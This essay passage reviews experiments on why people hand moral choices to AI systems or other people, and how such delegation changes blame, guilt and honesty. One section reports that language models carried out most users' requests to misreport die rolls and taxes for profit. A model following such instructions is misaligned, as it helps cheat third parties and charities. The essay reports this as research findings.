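A machine lacks the authority these participants looked for in a delegate. Nobody can sue it, as Moor pointed out, and a hospital that installs a ventilator program remains officially responsible for the program. If people delegate only to someone who can take responsibility, they would probably be as reluctant to hand a choice to a machine as to a coin or a junior colleague, and they would get little of the relief Danaher hoped for.

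But people may feel that a machine has taken some of the responsibility even if it can't. In the German survey of cancer screening, respondents held the AI partly responsible for a wrong diagnosis. A machine also has an advantage over a coin, because people who use it can believe that it will choose better than they would. The manager could then tell herself that her employees would get a better decision from the machine than from her.

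### A real choice between two charities

In *Trusting machines with morality*, the economists Nicola Hüholt and Nora Szech (2026) tested how attractive people find it to delegate a decision to a machine. Their 5,639 participants had to choose between two charitable donations. If a participant did nothing for 20 seconds, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net to protect one child. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International to give vitamin A to seven children. Both malaria and vitamin A deficiency can kill young children, and participants learned that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, ranked both programs among its best.

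Hüholt and Szech borrowed this structure from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person can let a runaway trolley kill several people or divert it so that it kills one. Their version also made participants choose between helping fewer or more people, with one outcome happening by default. The decision did not affect participants' own pay. In the first study, 68% rated the decision as morally significant or very significant.

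Hüholt and Szech let participants press a button to delegate the choice before making it. Some, selected at random, could delegate to an AI, and the others to another participant, whose choice the researchers would copy. Anyone who delegated would avoid the choice and never learn the result. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI worked or how good it was.

The first study had 800 participants, most of them students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The second had about 4,800 people from Germany and the United States, sampled to match each country's population by age and gender. Some of them faced a real decision, which the researchers carried out for one participant in ten, while the others only said what they would do. A follow-up with 592 Americans again used real decisions.

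| Study | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another person |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second study, all participants | 27.8% | 18.32% |
| Second study, real decisions | 29.74% | 15.93% |
| Second study, hypothetical decisions | 25.92% | 20.67% |
| Follow-up | 18.6% | 11% |

People were consistently more willing to delegate to the AI than to a human, but most of those who could delegate to the AI decided for themselves (83% in the first study and 72% in the second). In the second study, the difference between the AI and the human delegate did not depend significantly on country, age, gender or ethnicity.

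As with the earphones, people delegated hard choices more often. In the second study, 16.8% of those who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult, so most people in both groups made the decision themselves. Participants rated the difficulty after deciding, so some may have called the choice difficult to justify avoiding it.

Hüholt and Szech also tested whether people would delegate more if the decision meant causing a loss. Half of the first study's participants had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy, instead of which donation to make. The overall delegation rate was 12.56% when destroying a voucher and 11.19% when making a donation, a difference that could easily be chance. Delegation to the AI was slightly lower in the voucher version, at 16.24% compared with 17.73%. Delegation to another person was higher, at 8.96%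 compared with 4.52%, as Steffel's work would predict, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

This is a mild test of whether people avoid harmful choices, because only the description of the choice changed. Destroying one voucher left the other in place, so a charity received the same amount as in the version about giving. Steffel's participants, by contrast, had to put their boss in a worse hotel.

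### Why more people delegated to the AI

Concern about burdening another participant does not seem to explain why few people delegated to a person. In the follow-up, Hüholt and Szech told some participants that the other person had already decided and would not have to do anything more. Of these participants, 11.6% delegated to a person, compared with 11% of those who were not told this.

Participants gave different reasons for delegating to the AI than for delegating to a person. In the first study, 44% of those who chose the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, while fewer than 4% of those who chose a person said this. Of those who chose a person, 44% wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who chose the AI.

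The AI seems to have attracted about as many people who admitted to avoiding responsibility as the other participants did. They were 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI and 12 of the 27 who delegated to another participant, so the percentages differ mainly because the groups differed in size. The AI also seems to have attracted many more people who trusted its judgment, since 30 said they expected a better decision from it and only one expected that from another participant.

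Hüholt and Szech had given them no evidence for that trust. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the kind of human judgment that the other group could have copied directly. It might still have suited some delegators better than a random stranger would, because it took account of how much weight people gave to cost and to the number of children affected. But the participants knew none of this, so they could not answer Moor's question about the computer's competence.

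When the donation was real, people delegated more often to the AI but less often to another person. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people may feel they ought to make a real choice themselves if they can pass it only to another person. An AI offers a different way of deciding, which gives them a more acceptable reason to hand over the choice.

The rate of delegation to the AI was less than four percentage points lower in hypothetical decisions than in real ones, a relative difference of about 13%. Hüholt and Szech describe delegation to the AI as 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions, but that figure compares the change for the AI with the opposite change for people.

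The hypothetical version also did not require participants who kept the decision to choose a charity, so delegating saved them no effort. In the real version, participants who kept the decision had to choose a charity during a countdown. Wanting to avoid this could have contributed to the increase in delegation to the AI, but it cannot explain why delegation to a person fell.

### Do people talk themselves into trusting the AI?

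Hüholt and Szech think that some people raise their opinion of the AI because a higher opinion gives them an excuse to delegate. To test this, they asked everyone in the second study to rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that an AI could choose between the donations better than the participant, that the participant was fully confident in the AI's ability to choose well, and that AI can make good moral decisions.

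When participants could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 for real decisions and 2.63 for hypothetical ones. When they could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 for both. Participants were randomly assigned to each version, so the difference is unlikely to come from what they already believed about AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjusted their beliefs to suit themselves.

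The adjustment was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, or about a sixth of the typical spread in people's answers. Even the highest average was below 3, the middle of the scale, so participants still leaned towards doubting the AI. They gave their ratings after choosing whether to delegate, so a higher rating might be a justification they found afterwards rather than a reason they delegated. Some may also have sincerely concluded that an AI could do more than they had assumed, because having a real decision and an AI on offer gave them more reason to think about what it could do.

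People who delegated to the AI rated it about one point higher than people who declined the same offer. This difference is much larger, but it is weaker evidence of self-deception, because people who already trusted AI would be more likely to delegate to it.

People who delegated also felt less responsible. On a five-point scale, they rated how responsible they wanted to be about 0.76 points lower than people who decided for themselves, and about another 0.24 points lower if they delegated to an AI. Delegating may have reduced their sense of responsibility, or people who wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to delegate. Either way, the result counts against the prediction that people would treat a machine like a coin.

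If people trust a machine partly because it suits them, they may also be poor at checking it. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision and could then read an explanation of it. Many did, but those motivated to defend their existing views asked for the explanation less often, particularly if the AI had decided differently from them. Kuflik's requirement that people keep reviewing the machines they rely on would be hardest to meet with such users.

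### Choosing whom to dismiss

Many people enjoy giving money to charity, even if choosing between two charities is hard. Dismissing staff is closer to the choices that people dread. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) expected people to be more willing to let an algorithm decide on dismissals than on promotions, because they would want to avoid blame.

In the experiment, 288 students and young professionals, most of them German, were asked to imagine being the chief information officer of a large company. Each participant had to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants, using eight facts about each engineer. In one version, the company would promote everyone whose predicted score was above a threshold. In the other, it would dismiss everyone whose predicted score was below a threshold. Participants could make the predictions themselves or tie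 their predictions to an algorithm's.

Of the people deciding on dismissals, 25% used the algorithm, compared with 21% of those deciding on promotions. The difference was not statistically significant, so the results did not support Maasland and Weißmüller's main hypothesis. However, the experiment had too few participants to establish that people treat the two tasks alike. The results were compatible with the odds of delegating being somewhat lower for dismissals than for promotions, but also with their being more than twice as high.

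The setting may also have removed much of the unpleasantness. Participants only predicted performance, and a threshold they did not know determined who lost their job. Better predictions gave them a better chance of winning a gift voucher, and the employees were imaginary, so they could not blame anyone. A manager who has to choose which real employees to dismiss has a much stronger reason to hand over the choice.

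Seeing the algorithm's mistakes affected whether participants used it more than the type of decision did. Some participants first went through ten practice cases, which showed the algorithm's prediction beside each employee's actual score. Of these participants, 15% then used the algorithm, compared with 30% of those who had no practice cases. This is an example of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to let a machine decide even when it does at least as well as a person. The algorithm was wrong by an average of about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the participants were wrong by about 21.

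Since the two were almost equally accurate, people who rejected the algorithm lost very little. Those who used it without a test may have made the more serious mistake, if they assumed that a computer would be nearly perfect. Participants who had not seen the practice cases did think it was more accurate. Together with the charity experiments, this suggests that people are more willing to delegate to a machine when they know little about how well it performs.

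People were far more willing to delegate in a study of layoffs by the management researchers Elena Freisinger and Sabrina Schneider. They presented it at a conference in 2021 as *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* and published a journal version in 2024. Participants imagined that a site was closing and that they had to decide which employees to dismiss. According to a stol.it news report, *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI-Nutzung*, 58.5% of those whose own job included this task were willing to leave it to an AI trained to make rationally optimal decisions, compared with 49.3% of those standing in for a sick colleague.

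These percentages are about twice as high as Maasland and Weißmüller's. But describing a system as rationally optimal implies that it is competent, and saying that one would delegate is easier than doing it. The difference between the studies is a reason not to treat any of these rates as an estimate of how many managers would use such a program.

The lower figure for stand-ins need not conflict with Steffel's finding that people delegate more when they choose for others, because everyone in the layoff experiment was choosing for the employees who would lose their jobs. The stand-ins also had a duty to the colleague who had left them in charge. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), an account from Schneider's university, attributes their restraint to their sense of responsibility towards third parties. Another possible reason is that a stand-in can already tell herself that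 the decision belongs to somebody else.

Freisinger and Schneider also interviewed participants. According to Hüholt and Szech, the main motive for delegating to the AI was relief from the burden of responsibility. Few of the people who used the AI in Hüholt and Szech's own charity experiment gave this reason. The layoff may have felt like a heavier burden, or people may admit to such a motive more easily in a conversation about a difficult situation.

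### What the people affected prefer

A decision maker's relief does not show what employees want, so Freisinger and Schneider ran a second experiment from the employees' side. Summaries of the result differ. Freisinger and Schneider write in their abstract, reprinted in TU Ilmenau's *News am Fachgebiet Innovationsmanagement*, that people affected by the decision "do not generally prefer humans to AI". Hüholt and Szech report that affected people did favor a human when the manager was deciding in her own role and not standing in for anyone. Both summaries can be right, since people may prefer a human only in some situations.

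The figures in the news report are also mixed, with 36% accepting the AI's dismissal decisions and 56% rejecting them in interviews as "heartless". Some interviewees considered AI fair and better at analysing large amounts of data. Those who rejected its decisions doubted that it could judge the emotional effect of a dismissal and objected that it could not take responsibility for the consequences.

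The 36% acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would accept the same dismissal from a manager, since few people welcome losing their job, whoever decides it. The objections in the interviews are more useful. They show that some people want somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, and Susienka thinks they are owed this.

People may also feel differently when the decision affects their own prospects. In an online experiment in *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), participants completed tasks as workers and then chose either a human manager or an algorithm to decide whether they or another worker got a job. In the basic version of the experiment, they chose the manager more often. This does not contradict Freisinger and Schneider, because getting a job is different from losing one. But it does mean that a company would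 be taking a risk if it assumed its employees would be as happy with a program as the manager who wants to use it.

### What people say in the abstract

People tend to object when researchers ask more generally whether machines should make moral decisions. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) asked about dilemmas in driving, law, medicine and war. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, people disliked machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good. They thought a machine could not fully think or feel. The aversion was weaker if the machine was transparent or a human supervised it.

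Bigman and Gray did their work before most people had used an AI chatbot, so it is better evidence of attitudes in 2018 than of attitudes now. However, the 2026 consumer study of AI and moral decisions still found some reluctance.

This can be reconciled with the charity experiments, in which people preferred the AI to a human delegate, because someone could consistently prefer a doctor to a machine and a machine to a stranger. The human delegate in those experiments was a random stranger with no expertise and no authority to take responsibility, and Steffel's participants would also have hesitated to delegate to such a person. Bigman and Gray's respondents were judging machines in roles that usually belong to doctors, judges and other trained people.

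Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants also preferred making the decision themselves to leaving it to the AI, as one would expect if Bigman and Gray are right that people want humans to make moral decisions. The experiments conflict only on whether the minority who wanted to give the choice away would accept the delegate they were offered. No participant could choose among an AI, a stranger and a qualified person who would answer for the result, although a hospital or a company could offer all three.

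People's views also change with their own position. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2016 study in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but did not want to ride in one. Similarly, a person might tell a pollster that a machine should never decide who is dismissed, and still be tempted to use one when she has to choose whom to dismiss. She could be sincere both times, but her answer to the pollster is more likely to take account of the employees, because she has nothing to gain from it.

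### From a small donation to a hospital ward

In the charity experiments, at most $7 was at stake, and only one real decision in ten took effect. Whatever a participant chose, some children would get help they would not otherwise have had. The physician with one ventilator and two patients knows that one of them will probably die. Her much greater burden might make her delegate more often than the participants did, but she might also feel a much stronger duty to decide.

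Existing results do not show which effect would be stronger. In Steffel and Williams's experiment with doctors, raising the importance of the choice made no significant difference. In the charity experiment, making the decision real increased delegation to an AI and reduced delegation to a person. Neither study varied the stakes by nearly as much as the difference between a small donation and a death, and no experimenter could ethically do so.

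Hüholt and Szech's second study has a different limitation because it recruited participants online. They represent the German and American populations better than a group of students would, but few members of the public ever allocate ventilators or choose whom to dismiss. A physician has training, professional rules and colleagues who will ask what she did. Her hospital may also forbid her to delegate the choice or require her to follow the program, and either rule would make her own wish to avoid choosing matter much less.

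The participants were anonymous and nobody would confront them about their donation, so the experiments captured private discomfort better than fear of blame. *Algorithmic Delegation in Service Encounters* (2024) reports two experiments, with 477 and 1,634 participants, in which frontline service workers were more likely to delegate a decision to an AI when customers could see the decision being made. The workers were concerned about the impression they would make. A manager who has to face her staff might therefore be more tempted to let a program decide than an anonymous participant would be.

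According to *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint about people who use chatbots instead of deliberating themselves, evidence that they actually delegate decisions is still uneven. The charity experiment recorded real delegation, but each participant made only one such decision. People who make painful choices every week might delegate more as they become exhausted, or less as they become practised, and they would also have time to see how the machine's decisions turned out.

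## Experiments on how handing over a choice changes conduct and blame

Steffel's participants expected blame for a bad choice and looked for somebody who could take it. That does not tell us whether other people really blame a delegator less, or whether someone who can hand over a choice behaves worse. Economists have studied both questions with variations on the dictator game. In its basic form, one player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with a second player, who has to accept the offer. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but many give something away, so the game measures how much people will pay to be fair when nobody can force them.

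### Passing the blame to another person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) added a delegate and a penalty. Each group of four students in Zurich had 20 points to divide, with each point worth about $2.40. One student, the dictator, could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for himself and a second player and 1 point for each of two receivers. He could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards one of the receivers, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

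The second player knew no more than the dictator and stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to remove the usual reasons for delegating, such as expertise, so that any wish to avoid punishment would stand out. In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
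|---|---|---|
| Main version: the dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main version: the second player chose it for him | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die version: the dictator chose it | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die version: the die chose it for him | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the dictator's punishment by 69%. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and 17% did when receivers could not punish anyone. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with expected earnings of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other groups played ten rounds, receivers kept sparing the dictators who delegated, and delegation became more common.

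Bartling and Fischbacher offer a measure of responsibility that gives some reason to think the receivers were not being fooled. It is based on how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. In the main version, 39% of groups ended up with that split, and 40% of the players who received the decision chose it. Delegating therefore raised the probability by about one percentage point, while a second player who chose the unfair split raised it from 40% to 100%. By this measure, the second player was almost entirely responsible. But the dictator could have guaranteed a fair split and did not, and the receivers seem to have held this against him. They took 1.31 points from a dictator who had delegated, and only 0.75 from a second player who had never had a say.

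The die is the closest thing in this experiment to a machine. It protected dictators less well than a human delegate did, but it still cut their punishment by 36%. With a human delegate, receivers took about 5 points in total from the two players, whichever of them had chosen the unfair split, so delegating only moved blame from one person to the other. With the die, the total fell from 4.99 points to 3.66, perhaps because receivers could not take points from a die. Danaher hopes for a similar gap in blame when machines make tragic choices. The gap here was small, and most of the punishment still fell on the person who had rolled the die.

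### When the delegate is a machine

People may hand a task to a machine, but not to a die, because they expect it to do better than they would. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes an experiment that allowed for this motive. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's should count. About half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One randomly drawn answer then determined whether a third participant received a bonus. The decider gained nothing from a right answer, but the third participant could add up to €4 to the decider's pay or take up to €4 away.

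| Whose answer counted | Average reward after a wrong answer | Average reward after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her own (human delegate available) | €0.73 | €2.03 |
| The human delegate's | €0.83 | €2.09 |
| Her own (algorithm available) | €0.85 | €2.38 |
| The algorithm's | €1.30 | €2.70 |

Even after a wrong answer, most people's pay went up on average, so punishment here means a smaller reward. People who handed the choice to an algorithm that failed earned €0.45 more than those who failed by themselves, while people who handed it to a person who failed earned only €0.10 more. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

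The evidence for this is rather weak. The €0.45 difference was barely statistically significant and the €0.10 difference was not, but Feier and colleagues did not test whether the two differed from each other. Participants also gave €0.32 more when the algorithm had answered correctly than when the person had. That difference could be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the one after failures, so participants may have approved of using the algorithm whether or not it succeeded. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers had a contrary result. Observers gave larger rewards to people who delegated to a human than to people who delegated to a computer, whatever the outcome, according to Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018).

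Unlike the dictators in Zurich, Feier's participants did not seem to delegate to protect themselves. They were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person, and they delegated mainly when they thought they had made many mistakes. They were considering who was more competent, which fits Moor's view of when to delegate.

All of this concerns blame from other people. The physician with one ventilator may suffer more from what she thinks of herself, and Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment comes closer to measuring that. They recruited 399 people in Jena, most of them students, for a dictator game in which two dictators shared the decision. The unfair split gave each dictator 6 units and the recipient 1, while the fair split gave everybody 5. The unfair split took effect only if both dictators chose it. In one version, both dictators were people. In another, a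 computer replaced the second dictator and chose at random, picking each split as often as earlier human players had, and the person it replaced still received the second dictator's share. In a third version, a single dictator decided alone.

Dictators rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100 before they learned what it was. Those who shared the decision with another person rated their responsibility 14 points lower than those who decided alone, and those who shared it with a computer rated it about 16 points lower. The 2-point difference could easily be chance. Kirchkamp and Strobel report that the machine had no effect, which is right when the comparison is with a human partner. But compared with deciding alone, sharing the decision with a computer reduced felt responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person.

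Dictators also rated how guilty they would feel if the unfair split took effect. The average ratings in the three versions were within about 5 points of each other, with no significant difference. Sharing the decision may not have clearly reduced guilt because either dictator could block the unfair split, so anyone who chose it had passed up a certain way of preventing it. A physician who lets a program assign the ventilator has given up more control than these players did. Still, Danaher wants machines to relieve people of guilt as well as blame, and in this experiment people felt less responsible without feeling clearly less guilty.

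### Do people behave worse when they can delegate?

People might become more selfish if they can use a machine that makes selfishness easier to live with. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT make the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% chose it anyway, and they gave the recipient significantly less. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program performed the same steps, so that Tontrup and Sprigman could separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using an intermediary.

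Participants chose whether to involve the AI, and those with a prosocial outlook, who would normally be expected to give more, were more likely to do so. This counts against the suspicion that the AI merely attracted selfish people. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more use for an excuse. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it, which is odd because ChatGPT only delivered a code. That is closer to passing on a message than to making a decision in Moor's broad sense. The case resembles agency laundering, except that the people shifting the responsibility may be deceiving themselves.

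Some evidence suggests that people do not delegate choices mainly to have an excuse to give others. In the economic games reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players delegated slightly more often when their partner would not be told that an AI had decided (28% against 24% in one game, and 55% against 51% in another). An excuse meant for the partner would work better if the partner knew that an AI had decided. But players who delegated also did not have to justify their choice in writing, so some may have delegated only to avoid that task.

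### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied a plainer kind of wrongdoing in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a *Nature* paper that covers 13 experiments. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning 1 cent for each spot they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Other researchers have found that cheating at this task predicts real misconduct such as fare dodging.

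In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to instruct a machine to report them. The ways of instructing the machine differed in how openly a person had to ask for a lie.

| How the participant made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible results | about 75% |
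| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as before, so being forced to use the machine was not the cause.

Someone who turns a dial towards profit does not have to spell out the lie, as she would by writing a rule that turns every 1 into a 6, and can tell herself that the machine worked out the rest. Köbis and colleagues predicted more cheating with the examples and the dial for this reason, but they did not expect the fall in honesty that occurred when people wrote explicit rules. In an interview in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares the effect to shoplifting, where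 stealing something oneself feels different from sending a drone into the shop to fetch it. Some people may have left the dial near the middle without much idea of what would follow, but many knew what they were doing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in the dial version cheated as much as they could.

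Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In this die task and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in the tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed less often when the researchers added a warning. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, and a general reminder about fairness had less effect. All four models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

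These experiments are about gain, not relief from a painful choice. The honest report was obviously the right one, and the only reason to depart from it was up to 25 cents. The physician deciding which patient gets the ventilator faces two people who both have a claim on her, and she gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The fall from 95% to 15% is therefore not a forecast of how people will behave when they delegate decisions that distress them.

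The effect of vague instructions is one of two things that do carry over. A manager would probably never write a rule to dismiss everyone over 55 or anyone who has been ill. But she might well ask a program to keep the staff who will cost least over five years, then accept a list that would dismiss mostly the same people. Making her write the rule herself would guard against this, but it would also bring back much of the discomfort she wanted to escape.

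The other is the loss of a delegate who may refuse. Danaher considers it an advantage that a machine feels no distress. But the human agents who turned down the extra money presumably did so because cheating bothered them, and a deputy asked to draw up an unfair list might refuse for the same reason. A program that feels nothing will refuse only if somebody has designed it to. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

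### Delegation can also make people more generous

Köbis has since worked with Inês Terrucha on social dilemmas, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the good of others. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Terrucha works, reported the first results from a programme designed for 3,200 participants. The programme covers the dictator game and three games of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating gives the best result, but only if the other player cooperates too. In the Snowdrift Game, each player would like the other to do the shared work but would rather do it alone than leave it undone.

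Delegating to an AI reduced cooperation in those three games but made people more generous in the dictator game. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing the game themselves, which suggests they were guided more by calculation than by fixed feelings about machines. RC Trust gave no figures for the size of these effects.

This generosity is hard to reconcile with Tontrup and Sprigman's finding that people gave less through ChatGPT. One possible explanation is that Tontrup and Sprigman's AI carried out a transfer, whereas Terrucha and Köbis's participants had to give the AI a rule, a goal, training data or a prompt. People who have to set a policy in advance may pick one they would be happy to defend. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha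 and Suchon found that groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. They suggest a similar explanation, that an agent can serve as a commitment device, which keeps its owner from giving in to temptation or reacting to a betrayal halfway through. This would be a reason for a manager to set the criteria for dismissals before she knows who would be dismissed.

This benefit depends on people choosing a decent policy or agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose among human agents tended to pick the ones who would give least. When Köbis and colleagues showed people how several agents had reported die rolls in the past, people also preferred the dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans.

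### When a machine leaves people with more of the blame

In the experiments described so far, involving a machine either reduced blame or made no difference. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that it can also increase blame. In four studies with a total of 1,801 people, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

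The employee received between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI. This held for both serious and minor harms, even when participants imagined being the employee and might have been expected to blame the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as working within limits set by others, and the person as free to question and overrule it. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Whether people thought the AI had something like a mind did not explain the effect. This is a little surprising, because Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who see a mind in an AI are more inclined to blame it for wrongdoing. However, Joo did not study teams in which a person and an AI had to split the responsibility.

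People gave the AI some of the blame in these studies. In the last of them, people who imagined working with the AI kept about 56% of the responsibility for themselves and left about 44% with it. With a human colleague, they kept about 45%. The comparison shows that people share less responsibility with an AI than with a colleague, but not that using an AI is worse than working alone, since an employee who had processed the loans alone would have had nobody to share responsibility with. Nyilasy and colleagues also relied on imagined cases from a single industry and did not register their predictions in advance.

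In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) gave decision-makers a choice involving real money. They could take £4 for themselves, or take £2.40 and leave £1.60 for a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that recommended one of the options. A sample of 633 Americans then learned what sort of advice each decision-maker had received and which option he had chosen, and could spend up to 20 points of their own to reduce his pay.

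Evaluators spent 5.41 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, with almost no difference between advice from a person (4.35 points) and from the AI (4.33). They spent more if he had ignored advice to be generous, again with no significant difference between the two advisers. They assigned slightly more responsibility to the decision-maker if his adviser was an AI, but the gap was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Leib and colleagues suggest that this may be too small for people to spend points on. Evaluators also couldn't punish the adviser, so they may have given little thought to who it was.

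Other studies find no difference in how people blame humans and machines. In the 2024 experiment in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged military cases. They held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans, and they blamed the AI itself to a considerable degree. In *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, when a person and a machine had both acted independently, participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm. In the first two of the three studies, it did not matter whether that was the person or the machine.

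People who want a culprit can also turn on those who had nothing to do with the harm. Feier and colleagues recount that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed the people inside. In 2016, Danaher had warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a machine has done but there is no suitable person to punish. This desire to punish poses a difficulty for his later argument, which depends on people letting the matter rest.

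### Why the results disagree

Four of these experiments directly compare a machine with a person in the same role. They differ in what the decider did and whether he profited.

| Experiment | The decider's part | Did the decider profit from the bad outcome? | Effect of a machine instead of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Handed over the task | No | Larger reward after failure, on weak evidence |
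| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Made one of two joint choices | Yes | No clear difference in felt responsibility for the outcome, or in guilt |
| Leib and colleagues | Took advice, then chose | Yes | Equal punishment, slightly more responsibility |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked in a team, with the fault unclear | No | 7 to 14 points more responsibility |

Profit alone cannot explain why the results disagree, because the two that are furthest apart, in the first and last rows, both come from experiments where the decider gained nothing. Profit may still have some influence. In both experiments where the decider made money at somebody else's expense, the kind of partner hardly mattered, possibly because people were focused on the money.

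How much control the decider kept may explain the results better. Feier's delegators had given up the task, and everybody could see that the algorithm had given the wrong answer. Leib's decision-makers could have ignored their advice. Nyilasy's employee was part of the process throughout, and people assumed she could have stepped in. The German survey on cancer screening also fits, because the physicians made the final diagnosis and respondents held them slightly more responsible when they worked with an AI than with a colleague. If this is right, a person who has clearly handed over a decision can shift some blame to a machine, but a person who is still involved shifts less blame to a machine than they would to a colleague.

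The experiments also use different baselines. Feier and colleagues' main result compares delegating to a machine with doing the task oneself, while Nyilasy's compares a machine with a human partner. Both can be true if delegating to a machine reduces blame, but by less than delegating to a person does. The die in Zurich had this intermediate effect, as did the AI in Leib's responsibility ratings, though not in the punishments. Feier's result for human delegates does not fit, because delegating to a person hardly reduced blame there. But that experiment came close to a null result, so I would not treat it as decisive.

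All this is partly guesswork, because no one has varied these features one at a time. The measures also differ. Some experiments count money, while others ask people to divide responsibility on a scale where any share not assigned to the machine must go to the person. A better test would give everyone the same list of dismissals and vary only whether the manager chose it with a program's advice, approved the program's choice, or left the choice entirely to the program.

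The evidence so far suggests that signing a program's list will do little to protect a manager from blame. In Leib's experiment, following advice reduced punishment by about 20%, whether the advice came from a program or a person. Letting the program make the choice might protect her more. But the people assigning blame in these experiments never learned why someone had delegated, and her employees may well find out that she delegated because she could not face making the choice herself.

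## What happened when machines took over dull and dangerous work

Most people in these experiments gave up a single small choice. Employers have handed whole jobs to machines, often because, as Moor said, the work is too boring or too dangerous for people. Checking his claim against these cases means asking who was spared the work, whether anyone else took on a new burden, and whether the decisions got worse.

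### A slogan that few people define

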